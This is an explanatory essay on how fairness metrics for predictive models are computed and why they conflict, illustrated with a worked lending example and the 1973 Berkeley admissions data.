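# Fairness metrics in software tools: what they measure, what interfaces display, and why they conflict

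## What fairness metrics are computed from

A fairness metric is a number that describes how a predictive model treats different groups of people, or how consistently it treats similar people. A fairness tool is software that computes or displays such numbers. It may be a code library such as Fairlearn (for Python), a commercial service such as Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, a dashboard, or a research prototype. The models usually inform decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview, or release before trial.

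Psychometricians have studied the fairness of educational tests since the 1960s (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018, *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*). The current wave of fairness research grew rapidly after 2016, when journalists at ProPublica and the makers of COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, publicly disagreed about whether the score was biased.

Most of the metrics need only three facts about each person: what the model predicted, what turned out to be true, and which group the person belongs to.

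### Scores, thresholds and labels

A binary classifier is a rule that takes recorded facts about a person, such as income, debts and credit history, and returns one of two answers. Most classifiers work in two steps. A model produces a score, typically an estimate of the probability that the answer is yes, and a threshold turns the score into a prediction. If R is the score and t is the threshold, the prediction Ŷ is 1 when R ≥ t and 0 otherwise. The score need not come from machine learning. *Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of body mass index, which becomes a classifier for diabetes risk with a threshold of 30, though not a very good one.

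The best threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a bank earns $100 on a loan that is repaid and loses $400 on one that isn't. Approving an applicant who repays with probability p earns 100p − 400(1 − p) dollars on average, which is positive only when p exceeds 0.8. If the gain and loss were equal, the threshold would be 0.5. A budget can also set the threshold. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) considers programmes that can afford to help only the 10% or 25% of people with the greatest need, whatever their scores.

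The true label, Y, is the outcome the classifier is meant to predict, such as whether a loan applicant would repay. The word "true" is only partly accurate, and AWS's *Post-training Data and Model Bias Metrics*, the documentation for Clarify, uses the more careful term "observed labels".

The protected attribute, A, is the characteristic by which the tool groups people, such as sex, race or age. A bank can delete that column before training its model, but other features usually contain the same information. *Classification* gives the example of browsing history, where one visit to pinterest.com is very weak evidence of a person's gender but many such clues together are much stronger evidence. The fairness tool needs the attribute even when the model must not use it, because the tool compares groups defined by that attribute. It also matters how the attribute was recorded. The race categories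 in the COMPAS data come from a county sheriff's office, which recorded exactly one for each person, and the Fairlearn tutorial *Measuring Group Fairness* notes that nobody can tell whether defendants or police officers chose the category.

### The four counts

In this example, a lender has 200 applicants, 100 in group A and 100 in group B. The true label is positive if the applicant repaid, and the prediction is positive if the lender approved the applicant. Each applicant therefore falls into one of four cells in a table called the confusion matrix.

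| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay (true positive, TP) | 40 | 16 |
| Refused, would repay (false negative, FN) | 10 | 4 |
| Approved, would not repay (false positive, FP) | 10 | 16 |
| Refused, would not repay (true negative, TN) | 40 | 64 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is positive. In group A it is 50% (40 + 10 out of 100) and in group B it is 20% (16 + 4 out of 100). The base rate depends only on the people in the group and their true labels, so it would stay the same if the bank stopped using its model and approved everyone.

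Gaps of this kind are common in the datasets researchers use. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) lists several. In a German credit dataset, 73% of people over 25 count as good risks, compared with 58% of those aged 25 or under. In Adult, a widely used set of US census records, 31% of men and 11% of women earn more than $50,000.

Most group metrics compare selection rates, error rates or precision, which are all ratios calculated from the four confusion-matrix counts. Clarify offers eleven metrics for a trained model, most of which AWS describes as combinations of numbers from different groups' confusion matrices.

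Many credit models predict default rather than repayment, so they code default as the positive class. A creditworthy applicant whom the bank turns away is a false negative in the table above but a false positive in such a model. *Classification* calls this a frequent source of confusion. Comparing figures from two tools therefore requires knowing which outcome each one codes as 1.

### Metrics and criteria, groups and individuals

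A fairness metric is a number, and a fairness criterion requires certain numbers to be equal, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) write the standard group criteria in one general form, M(a) = M(b), where M is some measure taken on each group. If M is the share of applicants approved, the criterion is demographic parity. If M is the share approved among applicants who would repay, it is equal opportunity.

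A model either meets a fairness criterion or fails it, and a metric measures the size of the failure. One metric for demographic parity is the largest difference in approval shares between any two groups. Analysts can agree that this difference is eight percentage points and still disagree about whether to require equal approval shares. Since real models almost never achieve exact equality, someone also has to decide how large a gap to tolerate. *EARN Fairness* (2024) treats the tolerable gap as a separate question that remains open after people have chosen a metric.

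All the measures so far are group metrics, which compare a rate or an average across groups. These can include subgroups defined by two or more attributes, such as women under 30. Instance-level metrics start from individual people. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) makes the same distinction between comparisons of groups and similarity between data points.

The loan example shows why instance-level metrics exist. If two applicants in group B would both repay, but one is approved and the other refused, swapping their decisions changes none of the counts in the table and therefore none of the metrics computed from them. But if the applicant who loses the loan had the stronger application, the swap is unfair to that applicant. No group metric would show this, though an instance-level metric might. For example, Clarify's "counterfactual fliptest" checks, for each member of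 the disfavoured group, whether similar members of the favoured group got a different prediction.

### What the true label leaves out

Unlike any real bank's records, the table above contains a correct label for every applicant, including the 118 whom the bank refused.

Labels can be incorrect because they often stand in for something nobody can measure directly. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that wants to predict how good an employee will be and trains its model on performance reviews. If reviewers mark some groups down unfairly, the model learns to do the same. The company's fairness check then compares the predictions with the same biased reviews, so it detects little of the unfairness. Mitchell and colleagues observe a similar problem in lending, where repayment histories tend to cover only formal banks and so understate the record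 of immigrant communities who borrowed and repaid informally. A bank can also create a difference in default rates by charging one group higher interest, which makes its members more likely to default.

Suppose the records list 16 approved people in group B as defaulters, but four of them repaid. The correct counts are then 20 true positives and 12 false positives, and the base rate is 24%. The tool would still show 16 of each and a base rate of 20%, and nothing in its data would reveal the error.

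Such errors can make a fairness gap appear to shrink when it is growing. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) uses both clean and corrupted labels to study models that outline objects in pictures. On one dataset of faces, as the level of corruption rose from 50% to 75%, the accuracy gap between groups shrank from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the corrupted labels, but grew from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured against the clean ones. The paper calls this the "biased ruler effect". Outlining faces is very different from scoring loans, but the same effect can arise wherever labels are less accurate for one group than for another.

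Label errors also do harm during training. Ceccon and colleagues flipped positive labels to negative for disadvantaged groups in the training data of seven datasets, then tested the resulting models on clean data, which most users of fairness tools don't have. Biased labels, especially when combined with features that reveal group membership, did far more harm than having too few examples of a group, the more popular explanation for unfairness.

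Labels can also be missing. A bank learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them. In the example, it would see that 40 of the people approved in group A repaid and 10 defaulted, and that 16 repaid and 16 defaulted in group B. It could not tell which of the 50 people refused in A and the 68 refused in B were false negatives and which were true negatives. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The bank can still compute precision, which concerns only approved people, but not the base rate, the true positive rate or the false positive rate.

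Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that the equal opportunity gap is always exactly zero when it is computed on approved applicants alone. This holds however the lender treats the applicants it rejects, because among approved applicants, everyone who would repay has been approved, 40 out of 40 in group A and 16 out of 16 in group B.

Lenders' standard remedy is "reject inference", which fills in the missing outcomes with estimates. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes several variants. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the resulting error in a group's base rate equals the group's refusal rate multiplied by the average error of the estimates. If a bank's estimates are perfect for group A, but for group B they count 14 of the 68 refused applicants as people who would have repaid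 when the right number is 4, then group B's refusal rate is 0.68 and the average error is 10/68. Multiplying them gives an error of 0.10, so group B's estimated base rate is 30% instead of 20%, and the difference between the groups shrinks by a third. Groups that a lender refuses more often are more exposed to this error, and the lender cannot check the estimates without granting some of the loans.

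Fawkes and colleagues examined 14 benchmark datasets from fairness research to estimate how much such flaws matter in aggregate. They judged that 69% had labels that were biased proxies and 85% had selection problems. They then computed how far the true value of a metric could lie from the measured one. For a model trained on Adult to satisfy equalized odds (equal true and false positive rates), the true gap could be as large as the metric allows even if flaws affected at most 5% of labels and 5% of the population. This is a worst case, and an analyst who knows something about how the errors arose can narrow the range a lot. Demographic parity was the least sensitive to these flaws, and predictive parity (equal precision) was the most sensitive.

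Demographic parity can be computed without the true label. It uses only the decisions and the groups, both of which the bank knows in full. Mitchell and colleagues give this as one reason for preferring it when labels are missing or badly measured. However, it counts a refusal the same way whether the applicant would have repaid or defaulted.

A gap between groups is hard to interpret even when the labels are complete and accurate. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that a model which predicts as well as possible for every group will generally perform differently across groups whose circumstances differ. For example, unequal living conditions produce unequal rates of disease, and those alone can change an error rate. A gap may therefore come from the model, or from real differences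 between groups that the model describes accurately. It is not possible to tell from the counts which is the case, or whether the gap is acceptable.

### The design space

Between the counts and the number on a screen lie a series of choices, and "design space" is shorthand for all of them.

| Choice | What someone has to decide | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Base measure | Which quantity to compute for each group | Share approved, or share of good payers refused |
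| Grouping | Which attributes define the groups, how finely, and whom to leave out | Age in two bands or in ten |
| Comparison | How to set the groups' values against each other | A difference or a ratio |
| Threshold | Where a score becomes a decision, and how big a gap counts as a problem | Approve above 0.8; flag gaps over five points |
| Presentation | What appears on screen, and in what order | One overall score, or a chart for each metric |
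| Audience | Who reads the result and what they may change | The bank's analysts, a regulator, or applicants |

Evaluation choices that seem minor can decide the result of a fairness metric. Simson and colleagues trained 61,440 versions of a model that predicts public health insurance coverage from US census data. They then evaluated each model in 28 ways, varying whether they merged the racial minorities into one group, whether they dropped certain groups from the test, and which of seven populations they tested on. Every evaluation used the same metric, on which 0 means no gap between groups and 1 means the largest possible gap. For 94.51% of the models, the best and worst results differed by at least 0.9. Some of the 28 evaluations use options the researchers advise against, so the spread shows how far someone could manipulate the result more than how much honest analysts' results would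 vary.

Very small groups can cause large swings in a fairness metric even when no one is manipulating it. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports a model built on the COMPAS data with an equalized odds gap of 1.000, the maximum. Excluding every group with fewer than 30 test records, which together held eight of the 1,235 records, reduced the gap to 0.296.

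There is less evidence on presentation and audience, and it comes mostly from small studies of prototypes. In one of these, *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), three of five participants looked at the overall score first and opened the individual metrics only if it was low, so whoever designs that score has considerable influence over what people notice. The interface in *I think this is fair* (2025) gives users more control by letting them choose the features, metrics and thresholds.

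## Comparing groups: selection rates, error rates, precision and accuracy

Five measures come directly from the four counts in the loan example. Requiring any one of them to be equal across groups gives a fairness criterion.

| Measure | From the counts | As a probability | Group A | Group B | Criterion when equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all | P(Ŷ = 1) | 50% | 32% | Demographic parity |
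| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | P(Ŷ = 1) among people with Y = 1 | 80% | 80% | Equal opportunity |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | P(Ŷ = 1) among people with Y = 0 | 20% | 20% | Equalized odds, together with the row above |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | P(Y = 1) among people with Ŷ = 1 | 80% | 50% | Predictive parity |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | P(Ŷ = Y) | 80% | 80% | Equal accuracy |

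The lender's model passes three of these measures and fails two, with gaps of 18 and 30 points. Using the same 200 applicants, the lender could truthfully publish a report that shows no gaps, while a critic could publish one that shows both.

A metric's formula is a more reliable guide than its name, because the field has what Mitchell and colleagues call "wildly inconsistent terminology". Demographic parity, for example, is also called statistical parity, group fairness and disparate impact. Some tools also report a rate's complement instead of the rate itself. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) lists the equivalent pairs. Equal true positive rates are the same as equal false negative rates, for instance, and equal precision is the same as equal false discovery rates (the share of approved people who default).

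### Selection rate

A gap in selection rates can reveal that one group gets less of something valuable, such as loans or job interviews. *Common fairness metrics*, a guide to the Fairlearn library, calls this an allocation harm.

Selection rates can be calculated without true labels, but the case for making them equal usually depends on a belief about the labels. Fairlearn gives two such beliefs. The first is that the data misrepresent people, as when a firm that favoured men has records in which qualified women look unqualified. The second is that the data are accurate but describe an unjust situation, such as high recorded crime in a neighbourhood that the police watch too closely. If neither is true, a gap in selection rates may be a poor indicator of whether the model is fair.

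A decision maker can satisfy demographic parity while choosing carelessly in one group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raise this objection in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, crediting earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. Suppose the lender keeps its model for group A but picks 50 applicants at random from group B. Both selection rates are now 50%. On average, only 10 of the 50 people picked from group B would repay, so half of the group's good payers are denied loans by chance, and 80% of its borrowers default. *Classification* describes the same effect in hiring, where careless selection gives a group an undeserved bad track record. This can happen without malice, since a company with little data on a group will choose badly from it.

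The second objection is that demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor. A lender that knew the future would approve 50 people in group A and 20 in group B, a gap of 30 points, wider than the flawed model's 18. Hardt and colleagues think a predictor that always matches the actual outcome can hardly be discriminatory. How persuasive this is depends on whether one sees the outcome itself as fair. If group B defaults more often partly because banks charge it higher interest, a perfect forecast of default carries that unfairness into the next round of loans.

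### True positive and false positive rates

Hardt and colleagues proposed two alternatives that compare people with the same true label. A predictor satisfies equalized odds if, for both y = 1 and y = 0,

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b).

Equalised odds requires groups to have equal true positive rates (y = 1) and equal false positive rates (y = 0). Equal opportunity is weaker and requires only equal true positive rates, where y = 1 is the favourable outcome, such as repaying a loan or deserving a promotion. In lending, it means that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan whichever group they belong to. People who would default can still have different chances depending on their group.

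A gap in true positive rates means that good payers in one group are refused loans more often. The meaning of a gap in false positive rates depends on which outcome is coded as positive. In the loan table, a false positive is a loan that the borrower fails to repay, while in a model that predicts reoffending, it is a person flagged as dangerous who would have committed no further crime. Fairlearn also recommends equalized odds for diagnosing quality-of-service harms, where a system works worse for some people, as facial recognition has for people with dark skin. It suggests equal opportunity where an extra false positive is much less harmful than missing a true positive.

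Because these rates look only within people who share a label, they don't depend directly on how many such people a group contains. The selection rate does, as *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) points out. If p is the base rate,

selection rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p).

The approval rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50 for group A and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 for group B. The whole 18-point gap therefore comes from the difference in base rates. People will probably find the gap acceptable if they believe the base rates, but not if they think the labels are biased.

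A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, and Hardt and colleagues think this creates a useful incentive. Under equalized odds, a lender that predicts poorly for group B can't let that group bear the extra mistakes, so it has to accept worse performance elsewhere or collect better data.

The main objection to equalising error rates is that when base rates differ, the most accurate predictor generally has different error rates in each group, so equalising them makes predictions worse for somebody. In the loan example, where the lender earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $400 on each default, it breaks even on group A (40 × 100 = 10 × 400) and loses $4,800 on group B. A lender that cared only about profit would set a higher approval threshold for group B, which would lower the true positive rate for that group. *Classification* replies that unequal error rates raise the question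 of who bears the harm from mistakes, often a group that is already disadvantaged. If the predictions for that group cannot be improved, perhaps machine learning should not be used for the decision.

Bad lending rules can also satisfy equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues note that approving everybody or nobody satisfies it. A lottery that gives every applicant a 30% chance does too, since both rates are then 30% in every group. Equal opportunity leaves even more room for abuse. The lender could keep approving 80% of good payers in each group and also lend to all 80 people in group B who would default, perhaps because it profits from seizing their homes. The true positive rates would still match, but the false positive rates would be 20% in group A and 100% in group B. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) states more generally that equal true positive rates do not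 guarantee an equal burden of false positives.

Both criteria use the label as a measure of merit, so biased labels undermine them. *Classification* points out that biased labels undermine supervised learning in general.

### Precision

Precision is the share of positive decisions that turn out to be correct. For loans, it is the share of approved applicants who repay, which is 80% in group A and 50% in group B. According to *Classification*, the psychologists Einhorn and Bass considered requiring equal precision across groups for employment tests in 1971.

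A gap in precision means that an approval is a less reliable sign of repayment in one group than in the other. An investor who buys the lender's loans would have a reason to pay less for group B's, including the loans of borrowers who will repay. AWS reads lower precision in the disfavoured group as a possible bias against it, because a larger share of that group's approvals are false positives. But lower precision could also mean that the lender used a lower approval threshold for that group, which many people would call favouring it, so precision alone is not enough to tell which reading is right.

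Predictive parity requires approved applicants in both groups to be equally likely to repay, but it does not measure how many good payers the lender turned away. Suppose the lender approves only five people in group B, four of whom repay. Precision is now 80% in both groups, but the lender has turned away 16 of group B's 20 good payers.

The matching measure for refused applicants is the false omission rate, FN / (FN + TN), which is the share of them who would have repaid. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) lists it as one of five measures. In the original table, it is 20% for group A (10 of 50) and about 6% for group B (4 of 68). A refusal is therefore more often a mistake in group A, even though group A has the higher approval rate.

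### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct, so false positives and false negatives count equally. A gap in accuracy between groups is a reasonable first sign that a system works less well for one of them, provided the labels are correct for everyone, including people who were refused.

Accuracy can still be equal across two groups when the lender makes opposite errors in each. Suppose the lender approves all 50 good payers in group A plus 20 people who will default, and refuses everyone in group B.

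| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 50 | 0 |
| False negatives | 0 | 20 |
| False positives | 20 | 0 |
| True negatives | 30 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

All of group A's errors are loans to people who default, and all of group B's are refusals of people who would have repaid. Because 80% of group B would default, the lender reaches 80% accuracy there by refusing everyone, without examining any applications. *Classification* similarly warns that a model that always predicts a person won't die in a traffic accident next year would be almost always right but useless.

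Clarify's treatment equality metric compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups. In the original loan example, this ratio is 1 in group A (10 to 10) and 4 in group B (16 to 4), even though accuracy and both error rates match.

Hardt and colleagues write that equalized odds "enforces that the accuracy is equally high in all demographics". This is true separately of accuracy among good payers and accuracy among defaulters. Overall accuracy averages the two, weighted by the base rate, so it can still differ between groups with different base rates. In the loan example it is equal only because the model is right about 80% of good payers and 80% of defaulters. A model that was right about 60% of good payers and 95% of defaulters in both groups would satisfy equalized odds, but its overall accuracy would be 77.5% in group A and 88% in group B.

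### Calibration of scores

The measures so far describe decisions. Calibration describes the score from which the lender makes them. A score R is calibrated within groups if, for every value r and every group a,

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r.

In both group A and group B, 70% of people with a score of 0.7 repay. Calibration describes all the people with a given score together, so a person who scores 0.7 may have a different true chance of repaying.

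If the criterion fails, two people with the same score can have different true risks depending on their group. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) gives the usual argument that this is unfair because decisions based on the score are systematically less justified for one group than for the other. A lender who learns that a score of 0.7 corresponds to a true risk of 0.5 in group B also has an incentive to start considering group membership.

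A calibrated score can still produce different precision across groups. Suppose a lender approves everyone above 0.5, and most approved applicants score about 0.9 in group A and about 0.6 in group B. Precision will be near 90% and 60%, even though the scores are calibrated for both groups. *Classification* finds these conditions in US credit data, where repayment at a given score is broadly similar across racial groups but the score distributions are very different.

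However, precision can sometimes reveal a bad score. If the lender in the loan example approved only applicants who scored at least 0.8, and its score were calibrated within groups, at least 80% of approved applicants in each group would repay. Only half of those approved in group B do, so either the score overstates group B's chances of repaying or the lender used a lower threshold.

Ordinary training often produces calibration. *Classification* describes a random forest, a standard type of model, trained to predict income from census records for California, Texas and Florida. Its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for men and women. This generally happens when the model can predict group membership from the data, so requiring calibration may change current practice very little.

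Calibration also leaves a well-known loophole. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) describes "algorithmic redlining", in which a lender harms minority applicants by using only coarse information such as their neighbourhood and ignoring their credit history. In the loan example, the lender could give all 100 people in group B a score of 0.2. Exactly 20 of them would repay, so the score would be perfectly calibrated, but the lender would refuse all 20 at any sensible threshold.

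Calibration to the wrong label can be just as harmful. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite healthcare software that used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for their need for care. Providers spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software rated Black patients as healthier than they were. A score can therefore be calibrated for cost in every group and still be a very inaccurate measure of need.

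### Three families

Most of these criteria belong to one of three families, each of which *Classification* defines by a statement of independence. The notation U ⊥ V means that knowing V gives no information about U, and U ⊥ V | W means that V gives no further information about U once W is known.

| Family | Statement | In the loan example | Criteria for yes-or-no decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | R ⊥ A | The group gives no information about the score | Demographic parity |
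| Separation | R ⊥ A given Y | Among people who would repay, the group gives no information about the score; the same holds among people who would default | Equalized odds; equal opportunity is half of it |
| Sufficiency | Y ⊥ A given R | Among people with the same score, the group gives no information about who repays | Equal precision and equal false omission rates; predictive parity is half of it |

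When a model outputs decisions instead of scores, the decision Ŷ replaces the score R in these definitions. The loan model satisfies separation completely but fails independence and sufficiency. This result is typical because, when base rates differ, a useful but imperfect model generally cannot satisfy criteria from two families at once. Equal accuracy across groups does not belong to any of the three families.

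Calibration within groups implies sufficiency but is slightly stronger. A credit score that runs from 300 to 850 can't be calibrated, because its values aren't probabilities. It can still satisfy sufficiency if people with the same score repay at the same rate in every group. If 90% of people who score 700 repay, for example, replacing 700 with 0.9, and every other score with its own repayment rate, gives a calibrated score.

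Separation also has a weaker version for scores. The R package *Fairmetrics* (2025) compares the average score of people with a positive label across groups, which it calls balance for the positive class, and does the same for the negative class. If good payers average 0.8 in group A and 0.6 in group B, the positive class is out of balance by 0.2. Elzayn and Goldin relate this to horizontal equity, the principle that people who are alike in the relevant respect should be treated alike. Full separation requires the whole distribution of scores to match, not just the average, and Hardt and colleagues note that any single threshold applied to such a score satisfies equalized odds.

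The choice of family makes a large difference on real data. *Classification* applies several lending rules to US Federal Reserve data on the 2003 credit scores of 174,047 people, and assumes that a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns. When the lender set each racial group's threshold to maximise profit, the true positive rate for Asian borrowers was twice the rate for Black borrowers. When it equalised acceptance rates, the false positive rate for Black borrowers was more than three times the rate for Asian borrowers. In Hardt and colleagues' original analysis, the lender earned more with a single threshold for everyone than under separation, and more under separation than under independence. These comparisons only change the thresholds on a finished score, so they may overstate the losses of a lender that could retrain its model to meet the criterion.

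### Conditional demographic parity and the Berkeley case

Equal selection rates may be too crude when applicants are applying for different things. Conditional demographic parity compares selection rates only among people who share some further characteristic W:

P(Ŷ = 1 | W = w, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | W = w, A = b) for every value w.

In the notation above, this is Ŷ ⊥ A | W. A lender might use loan size as W, and a university might use the department. Separation for decisions has the same form, with the true label as W.

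The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973. The university admitted about 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell calculated that it had admitted 277 fewer women than it would have at equal rates, a shortfall far too large to attribute to chance. Departments made most of the decisions, so the three researchers looked for the ones responsible. Of the 85 departments they could test, only four had a statistically significant shortfall of women, totaling 26 women, while six had a significant shortfall of men, totaling 64 men.

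The six largest departments, as Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, present them, show how this could happen.

| Department | Share of women admitted | Share of men admitted | Women applying | Men applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 62% | 108 | 825 |
| B | 68% | 63% | 25 | 560 |
| C | 34% | 37% | 593 | 325 |
| D | 35% | 33% | 375 | 417 |
| E | 24% | 28% | 393 | 191 |
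| F | 7% | 6% | 341 | 373 |
| All six | 30% | 45% | 1,835 | 2,691 |

More than half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, while over 90% of the women applied to the other four departments, which rejected most of theirs. If every department had admitted women at the same rate as men, about 555 women would have been admitted. The actual number was 557, according to R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley*. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

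Conditional parity doesn't hold exactly in the table either, since department A favoured women by 20 points. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel in a total, so the criterion has to apply within each department. Bickel and colleagues found that, across the whole university, departments admitted 60 more women than expected from each department's overall admission rate. They concluded that admissions committees had been fairly even-handed and that the bias arose earlier, from the "socialization and education" that steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields.

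That conclusion depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the admissions figures, such as that the men and women applying to a department were equally qualified. If only exceptionally strong women applied to engineering, equal admission rates would mean that engineering held women to a higher standard. The statistician William Kruskal made the more general objection that splitting the data by department can mislead when some unrecorded factor affects both the choice of department and the admission decision. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) notes that most fairness papers that use the example ignore this problem, and proposes statistical tests that allow for such a factor.

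The choice of W matters just as much, because it determines which differences count as legitimate. *Classification* warns against conditioning on a variable that is itself the means of discrimination. For example, an employer who demands a needless degree to exclude a group will pass a test that compares only people with the same education. In *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) argue that whether such a difference is acceptable under EU law depends on the case and the justification.

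For this reason, *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) proposes conditional demographic disparity, which measures the size of the gap and leaves people to judge whether it is unfair. Clarify includes a version that compares a group's share of the rejections with its share of the acceptances. In Berkeley's six largest departments, women made up 46% of the rejections and 32% of the admissions, a disparity of 14 percentage points. When the disparity is computed within each department and averaged in proportion to department size, it is about minus two points, slightly in women's favour.

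An analyst who tries many splits will eventually find a gap by luck. Bickel and colleagues examined 85 departments at Berkeley. The one with the strongest bias against women had a result that chance alone would produce 69 times in 100,000, but the probability that at least one of the 85 would look that bad by chance was nearly 6%.

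## Turning group rates into one reported number

The lender in the loan example approved 50% of group A and 32% of group B. A fairness tool usually condenses such rates into one number. With two groups, it can subtract one rate from the other or divide one by the other. With more groups, someone also has to decide what to compare each group with and how to combine the comparisons.

### Difference or ratio

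The lender's approval rates differ by 18 percentage points, or 0.18, and the lower rate divided by the higher is 0.64. A tool that flags differences above 0.20 would pass this lender, but a tool that flags ratios below 0.80, the cut-off in the four-fifths rule of US employment law, would fail it.

The difference and the ratio disagree most when rates are low. *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* (Yeh, Metevier and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that wrongly labels 2% of Black people and 1% of white people as likely to reoffend. The difference is one percentage point, which sounds negligible, but the ratio is 0.5 because the model makes this mistake twice as often with Black people. If the rates were 91% and 90%, the difference would still be one point, but the ratio would be 0.99.

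To put both measures on a scale where 0 means no gap, Yeh and colleagues subtract the ratio from 1. They then show that

1 − ratio = difference / larger rate.

Since no rate exceeds 1, the ratio gap is always at least as large as the difference, so limiting the ratio gap to 0.05 also keeps the difference within 0.05. The reverse isn't true, since rates of 4% and 0% differ by only 0.04 but have the largest possible ratio gap.

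Whether a tool reports a difference or a ratio affects how much evidence a passing result provides. Yeh and colleagues generated 1.5 million simple models with random parameters for each of several settings, using the COMPAS data and a collection of political statements labelled true or false. When the models couldn't use race or party affiliation, the differences in error rates tended to be small, while the ratio gaps still ranged from 0 to 1, so a small difference was weak evidence that anyone had made the model fair. The choice of measure hardly mattered for accuracy, because most accuracies lay between 0.3 and 0.7, where the two measures rise and fall almost together.

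Yeh and colleagues also asked five teams of fairness researchers why they had used the difference, and all five said they had followed earlier papers. Yeh and colleagues recommend using the ratio unless the application gives a reason not to, or reporting both.

The ratio has a weakness too, because it depends on which outcome the analyst counts. The lender's approval rates have a ratio of 0.64, but its refusal rates, 50% and 68%, have a ratio of 0.74. In the reoffending example, the model correctly clears 98% of people in one group and 99% in the other, a ratio of 0.99. The difference between two rates is the same size whichever outcome the analyst counts. When rates are low, one person can also change the ratio a lot. If the model wrongly flags two of 100 people in one group and one of 100 in the other, one more mistake in the second group moves the ratio from 0.5 to 1. Printing the two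 original rates beside the summary would prevent most of these misreadings.

### The reference point

AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), an open-source library from IBM, requires the user to name a privileged group. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) define this in *AI Fairness 360* as a group that has historically had a systematic advantage. Subtracting the privileged group's rate from the other group's gives a signed result, so the loan model scores −0.18 if A is the privileged group. Fairlearn subtracts the lowest rate from the highest by default, so the user doesn't have to decide which group is privileged, but a result of 0.18 doesn't show which group is worse off.

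Fairlearn can also compare each group's rate with the overall rate. The lender approved 82 of 200 applicants, or 41%, so each group's rate is nine points from the overall rate, and the reported gap is nine points instead of 18. When one group is larger, the overall rate is closer to that group's rate. If group A had 900 applicants and group B had 100, with the same group approval rates, the overall rate would be about 48%, two points below A's and 16 above B's.

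Another option is to compare each group with everyone outside it, as Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) do in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. They note that comparing it with the whole population instead makes little difference when the group is small.

Merging several groups into one reference group can hide large gaps. Suppose the lender approves 50% of group A, 32% of group B and 68% of a new group C, all of equal size. An analyst who compares A with everyone else finds 50% on both sides and reports no gap, although B and C are 36 points apart. This mistake is realistic because some software forces users to merge groups. Most of the open-source fairness tools surveyed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) could handle only two groups at a time. The same was true of most of AIF360's group metrics.

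### Combining several groups

Lum and colleagues use the term "meta-metric" for a formula that combines many groups' rates into one number. They list several, most of which appear in existing papers or tools. In the table below, two lenders each serve four groups, and "average" means the unweighted average of the four rates.

| Summary | Lender 1: approves 50%, 48%, 46%, 32% | Lender 2: approves 50%, 50%, 32%, 32% |
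|---|---|---|
| Highest minus lowest | 18 points | 18 points |
| Lowest divided by highest | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Largest distance from the average | 12 points | 9 points |
| Average distance from the average | 6 points | 9 points |
| Standard deviation (square root of the variance) | 8.2 points | 10.4 points |

Summaries that use only the highest and lowest rates give both lenders the same value. The largest distance from the average makes Lender 1 look worse, because one of its groups is far behind the rest. The average distance and the standard deviation make Lender 2 look worse, because half of its groups are behind. Someone worried about a single neglected group would want a different summary from someone worried about how widespread the problem is. None of these formulas accounts for group size.

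All of these metrics also treat closer rates as better. *M²FGB* (2025), a paper on training models to be fair to subgroups, identifies this assumption as a main drawback of gap metrics. Suppose one model approves 90% of good payers in group A and 80% in group B, while another approves 75% in both. Any gap metric favours the second model, although it turns away more good payers from each group. The paper instead judges a model by its worst-off group, an idea it takes from the political philosopher John Rawls. This favours the first model, whose lowest rate is 80% rather than 75%. But it also gives a model with rates of 99% and 80% the same score as one with 80% for both groups.

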